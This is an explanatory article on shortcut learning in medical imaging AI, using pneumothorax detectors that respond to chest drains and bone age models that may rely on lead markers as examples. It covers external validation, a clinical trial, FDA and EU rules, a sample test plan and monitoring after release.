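Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from research models. Winkler and colleagues, however, tested commercial skin networks and found that surgical ink and scale bars caused many false alarms. Researchers in Munich have published unusually detailed tests for chest drains, but they tested public algorithms and internal prototypes, not products on sale.

In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues first tested two algorithms trained on public X-rays with labels extracted automatically from reports. One was CheXNet, a well-known research algorithm. On 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, CheXNet detected one-sided pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.765, and the other algorithm with an AUROC of 0.704. When the researchers compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with patients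 who had a drain but no pneumothorax, the algorithms could no longer tell which patients had a pneumothorax.

The algorithms may still have detected the air around the lung, which could have raised one patient's score by about as much as the drain raised the other's. The consequence for an untreated patient is the same either way.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, followed the problem through the development of a new model. Several of them worked at Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment. They tested CheXNet and three prototypes on 3,062 X-rays from the Munich hospital. The table gives the AUROC of two of the prototypes for detecting a one-sided pneumothorax.

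| Prototype | All cases | Cases with a drain | Cases without a drain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 | 0.166 |
| Final | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.061 |

The size of the pneumothorax can hardly explain why the intermediate prototype did so much worse on patients without a drain. The researchers had also recorded size, and the air gap was under 1 cm in 40% of the cases with a drain and 41% of those without. Gaps over 2 cm were slightly more common in the patients without a drain (32% against 28%).

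The final prototype was trained on fewer images (75,067 instead of 112,120), but annotators had outlined the pneumothorax in every training image that showed one. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines with narrowing the gap, and they may well be right, but the two prototypes differed in other ways. The intermediate one already had outlines for 47% of its positive images. The final one also used no positive labels taken automatically from reports, and its X-rays came from various hospitals, including the one that supplied the test images (3.4% of the total). Isolating the effect of the outlines would require training the same network on the same images with and without them.

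Hospitals might use such software to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. In Munich, reports took an average of 1 hour 30 minutes for X-rays with a pneumothorax and 1 hour 40 minutes for those without, so there was room for improvement. But a program that gives its highest scores to patients with drains would put people whose treatment has already begun ahead of untreated patients.

Tests of commercial software have their own selection problems. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* describes a test of one company's software at a single Japanese centre. The test included only patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, because the researchers needed the CT scan to establish who really had a pneumothorax. They acknowledge that this probably brought in more severe cases. Requiring a CT scan was reasonable, but patients ill enough to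 need one may differ from those whose doctors have only an X-ray.

Harm from a shortcut would be hard to recognise in a single patient. When software misses a pneumothorax in someone without a drain, the mistake looks like any other. A hospital would see the pattern only if it compared many patients with and without drains, so it cannot take a lack of complaints as evidence that its software has no shortcuts.

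### What external validation can and cannot prove

If a model performs as well at new hospitals as in its developers' own tests, it probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the training hospitals, such as a printed tag or the noise of one scanner. Testing at new hospitals, called external validation, also exposes much of a model's fragility, because other hospitals produce images with unfamiliar brightness, sharpness and positioning. However, it cannot rule out that the model relies on a cue that accompanies the diagnosis at every hospital.

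Chest drains are such a cue, and the result of an external test can depend heavily on how many of the patients have one. Suppose a hospital has the same kind of patients without pneumothorax as in Munich, but a different share *d* of its pneumothorax cases have drains. The intermediate prototype's AUROC would then be

AUROC = d × 0.767 + (1 − d) × 0.601.

The same calculation works for the final prototype with its own two values.

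| Share of cases with a drain | Intermediate prototype | Final prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.750 | 0.886 |
| 75% (about the Munich share) | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| 20% | 0.634 | 0.843 |
| None | 0.601 | 0.831 |

A company that validated the intermediate prototype in intensive care could report 0.75 from an outside hospital, but the same software would perform considerably worse in an emergency department. The true difference might be smaller than in the table, because an emergency department would also have fewer patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, the patients most likely to get a falsely high score.

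External validation can detect this problem if the test data record which patients had drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports CheXNet's results separately by pneumothorax size and whether a drain was present. Without drains, CheXNet did poorly at every size, and its performance rose notably with the share of treated cases. In another group of patients, doctors training in radiology did significantly better than CheXNet when their judgements were combined, and doctors training in other specialties also did better.

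A bone age model that used the lead letter as a ruler for hand size might pass external validation, because many hospitals use such letters and the link with hand size would hold at most of them. At a hospital with bigger letters, the model's estimates would be a little too young. The developers might attribute this to local differences in reading bone age and add a constant to correct it, which would hide the evidence of the shortcut without removing it.

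Developers can choose outside hospitals where the size of the letters carries no information about the hand. One hospital might use no letters, and another might add them by software at a fixed size in the image. If the model did worse at these hospitals than at others with similar patients, there would be good reason to suspect that it relies on the letters. Three hospitals with different markers are therefore a better test for this shortcut than ten that all use the same ones.

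Developers without outside images can leave each of their own hospitals out of training in turn and test the model on it, as Howard and colleagues did with tissue slides. This gives an early estimate of how much performance may fall at other hospitals, but it also fails to detect reliance on a cue that all the developers' hospitals share.

### What a clinical trial adds

Doctors usually see a model's estimate next to the image and make the final decision themselves. They may correct its mistakes, reject a correct estimate or accept a wrong one, so the model's accuracy alone doesn't show how well doctors will perform when using it. A randomised trial can measure that directly.

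David Eng of Stanford University and his colleagues ran such a trial for bone age in six US radiology departments between 2018 and 2019. According to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*, the team had trained the model on nearly 13,000 hand X-rays. In the trial, 93 radiologists read 792 examinations with the model's estimate and 739 without it. Under the trial's registration, Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the radiologists would know the estimate came from an algorithm, and their own reading would be final.

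Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, reports that the radiologists were faster and more accurate overall with the model's help, although the results varied among the centres. This is much stronger evidence of a practical benefit than a score on stored images, because the readings took place during normal work and random assignment makes it unlikely that easier patients explain the difference.

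The trial does not show which cues the model used. Suppose that, without help, doctors misjudge bone age by 6 months on average in every kind of child. With help from a model that relies partly on hand size, their error falls to 5 months in the 98% of children whose hands are about the usual size for their bones, but rises to 12 months in the other 2%. The average error is

0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 12 = 5.14 months.

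The trial would show an improvement, which would be real for most children. But the error would have doubled in the small group whose size and maturity don't match, and only about 16 of the 792 examinations would be of these children. Detecting the harm would require a trial with many more of them, or a separate study of the group.

Doctors might catch some of these errors, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestions (automation bias). A bone age that is 8 months too low would not look absurd, because two experienced readers can differ by that much.

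The variation among the six centres might come from differences in their patients, equipment or markers, or in how far their radiologists trusted the model. If the images are still available, researchers could test the effect of the markers by resizing the letters and rerunning the model, without involving new patients.

### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the most relevant official text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a set of draft recommendations on what companies should submit to sell medical software that uses AI. It describes how a model can learn features peculiar to certain scanners, hospitals or groups of patients, for example if one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients or if the melanoma photographs include a ruler. The FDA also warns that these false associations with disease are especially hard to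 spot when the validation data contain them too.

The recommendations that bear most directly on shortcuts are these:

- Test images should generally come from hospitals that supplied none of the development data. Three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate.
- Companies should report results separately by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment, and by other factors that could distort performance.
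- Companies should check how well the model copes with foreseeable changes in the images, to an extent that depends on the risk.
- Developers should not see the test data, and should process test images only as the finished product would.
- Companies should have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

A company that followed this advice would find many shortcuts, particularly those based on a hospital or a machine, but the sections on data and validation don't describe a dedicated test for shortcuts. Lead letters and chest drains would presumably fall under "other relevant confounding factors", so the company would have to think of them itself. The subgroups also don't have to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the company makes a specific claim about them. For instance, if a model had a measured sensitivity of 80% on 50 untreated pneumothoraces, the margin of error would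 be about 11 percentage points either way.

These recommendations are also nonbinding. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026, and had put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, described a firmer obligation, saying that companies must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in those patients. That is sensible, but the FDA draft notes that a model can learn spurious features even from representative data. For example, if 75% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, a representative training set will have the same proportion, and a network can learn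 to look for drains.

European Union law treats diagnostic software as a medical device, so manufacturers must support it with clinical evidence and keep monitoring its performance after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including examining the data for biases that could affect people's health. Neither law requires a specific experiment, such as changing the size of a marker.

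Reporting checklists also set out what a paper should disclose. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Good reporting makes some shortcuts easier to suspect. For example, a reader can notice that all the positive images came from one hospital. But these checklists don't set a standard of performance, so a paper could meet them even if its model estimated bone age from lead letters.

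### A validation plan for a bone age model

No rule prescribes the exact tests, so a developer has to design them around the cues the model is likely to use. For bone age, these include the presence, size and style of the letter, the hospital, the machine, the brightness of the image and the position of the hand. The developer should write down the tests and the passing limits before anyone sees the results. The figures below are only examples, and doctors who treat growth disorders should set the real ones.

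| Test | What the developer measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the letter from 10 to 22 pixels on 300 X-rays | Average change in the estimate | 2 months |
| The same 300 X-rays | Share of children whose estimate changes by more than 6 months | 1% |
| 60 children with small hands and mature bones | Average error, including its direction | 4 months |
| 60 children with large hands and delayed bones | Average error, including its direction | 4 months |
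| Each outside hospital and type of machine | Average difference from the doctors' readings | 3 months |

The developer first audits the training data by measuring the height of the letter in each image, after any cropping and rescaling, and trying to predict bone age from that height alone, separately for boys and girls. Suppose that always guessing the average bone age gives a mean absolute error of 33 months, and a simple curve based on the letter's height gives 24. The height then carries a good deal of information about bone age, which a network could use. If both errors are 33 months, the height is probably useless in these data, though the letter's style might still reveal the hospital.

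**Changing the marker.** The next test uses the letter-resizing experiment, with a plain square as a control. Suppose that the average estimate falls by 1.2 months as the letter grows, and that the change varies between children with a standard deviation of 3 months. With 300 X-rays, the standard error is

3 ÷ √300 = 0.17 months,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 months. The model passes because the whole interval is below 2 months. With only 10 X-rays, the interval would run from roughly −1 to 3 months. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant effect, but the test would not have ruled out a change of 3 months. The plan should therefore require the whole interval to stay within the limit, because otherwise a smaller test would be easier to pass.

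The 2-month limit is a judgement. The best models have errors of about 4 months on the competition images, and a lead marker should not change the estimate by more than half of that. A limit of zero could not be verified, because no finite test could prove that a marker has no effect.

The average change can also be small when a few children have large changes, so the table has a separate limit for them. If none of *n* X-rays shows a change of more than 6 months, the true share of X-rays with such changes could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. That is 1.5% for 200 X-rays and 1% for 300, so the developer needs at least 300 X-rays with no large changes.

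A bone age model should be tested on children with growth disorders, with separate results for those with small hands and mature bones and those with large hands and delayed bones. A shortcut based on hand size would cause opposite errors in the two groups, which would cancel out in a combined average. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 months, the average error measured in 60 children has a margin of about 2 months either way. A model whose estimates were 1.5 months too young on average would pass, since its true average error is unlikely to exceed 3.5 months. With 20 children, the margin would be about 3.5 months, and the same result would not be good enough.

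Several doctors should read each of these X-rays independently. The X-rays should also be in their usual form, with the letter still in the image if the product will receive it that way.

If the model fails, the cause could be the letter or the unusual shape of the bones. To test the letter's effect, the developer can cover it with a small patch of background and run the model again. If the bias shrinks, the letter was at least part of the problem. If it stays the same, the model may need more training images of children with these disorders.

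The developer should test the model at outside hospitals, including some where the letter has no fixed relation to the size of the hand. Results should be reported separately for each hospital and machine, because if estimates were 5 months too young at one hospital and 5 months too old at another, the average error would be zero.

A developer who blacks out everything around the hand has less to test, but should still check that the mask removes letters that touch or overlap the fingers. An X-ray with a letter pasted at the tip of the thumb would be a good test.

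If a model fails, the developer can correct it but needs new images for the next test, because repeated attempts on the same images would gradually fit the model to them. In its draft, the FDA asks companies, for a related reason, to identify the version they tested so that reviewers can see whether anyone adjusted the model based on the test data.

### Monitoring after release

Conditions can change after a model has passed every test. Suppose a hospital replaces its 12 mm letters with 16 mm ones. In the earlier example of a teenager's hand, the letter would grow from about 12 to 16 pixels in the rescaled image. The estimate from the model that passed the marker test changed by 0.1 months per pixel, so it would fall by only 0.4 months. If a model's estimate changed by 1 month per pixel, it would fall by about 4 months.

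The hospital could detect such a change by tracking the average difference between the model's estimates and the doctors' readings for each machine. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 8 months, the average difference over 100 children has a standard error of 0.8 months, so a shift of 4 months would be easy to see. A hospital that sees 20 children a month would need about two months to detect the same shift with reasonable confidence.

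If radiologists see the model's estimate before they decide, its errors may influence their readings, and the difference between the two may stay small even when the model is wrong. The hospital should therefore set aside a random sample, perhaps one X-ray in twenty, for a doctor to read without seeing the estimate. It should also record changes in markers, machines and image-processing software, so that staff can connect a shift in the results with its likely cause.

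Tracking averages won't reveal errors in a few unusual children, or a shortcut that was there from the start, since it wouldn't change the averages. To look for these, the hospital or manufacturer can review all cases in which the model and the doctor strongly disagree and check whether they tend to involve unusually small or large hands.

US law already requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a bone age that is 10 months too low may not lead to anything that someone would report. The child might receive a treatment at the wrong time, and the doctor might never connect the mistake with the software.

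Updates are another reason to repeat the tests, because retraining on new images may reduce the average error and still teach the model a new shortcut, especially if most of the new images come from one hospital. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on plans that let a company and the agency agree in advance on certain later changes to a model. Such a plan for a bone age model could include the marker test and tests on the two groups of children with growth disorders, with the same limits as before release.

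### Cost and missing records

The marker test is fairly cheap, although manufacturers, particularly small companies, may object that all this would be too expensive. The test requires no new patients and no retraining. With four letter heights, and a plain square for comparison at each height, 300 X-rays require 2,400 predictions, which a computer can produce quickly. Most of the work is erasing the original letters without damaging the image.

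Testing a model on children with rare disorders is the expensive part of the evaluation, because a single hospital may see only a few of them and several doctors have to read every image. But Skaf and colleagues have shown that it is possible to collect a large enough group. Companies could share the cost if an independent organisation kept one collection and ran every company's model on it. That organisation would have to keep the images private, because testing a model on images it was trained on wouldn't show how well it works on new patients.

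Missing records are a more serious obstacle, because developers can't test a subgroup they can't identify. They need complete records only for the test images, though, not for hundreds of thousands of training images, and people can fill in many of the missing details by looking at the images. In Munich, Rueckel and colleagues had about 6,000 X-rays labeled for drains and pneumothorax size, and used half of each subgroup for the evaluation.

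Nobody can determine a child's age or the size of a pixel by looking at an image. Hospitals usually have this information and could keep it when they remove identifying details. A company that collects new test images can ask for it at little extra cost. For older images, the FDA accepts in its draft that some patient characteristics may be unavailable, but it asks companies to explain why and to justify using the data without them.

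If a company cannot find enough children with a particular disorder, it can exclude them from the product's approved use until it has tested the model on them. Their doctors would still read the X-rays by hand, as they do now. This is a loss, since these children are among those who need the test most, but an unchecked estimate could lead doctors to delay treatment or start it too early.
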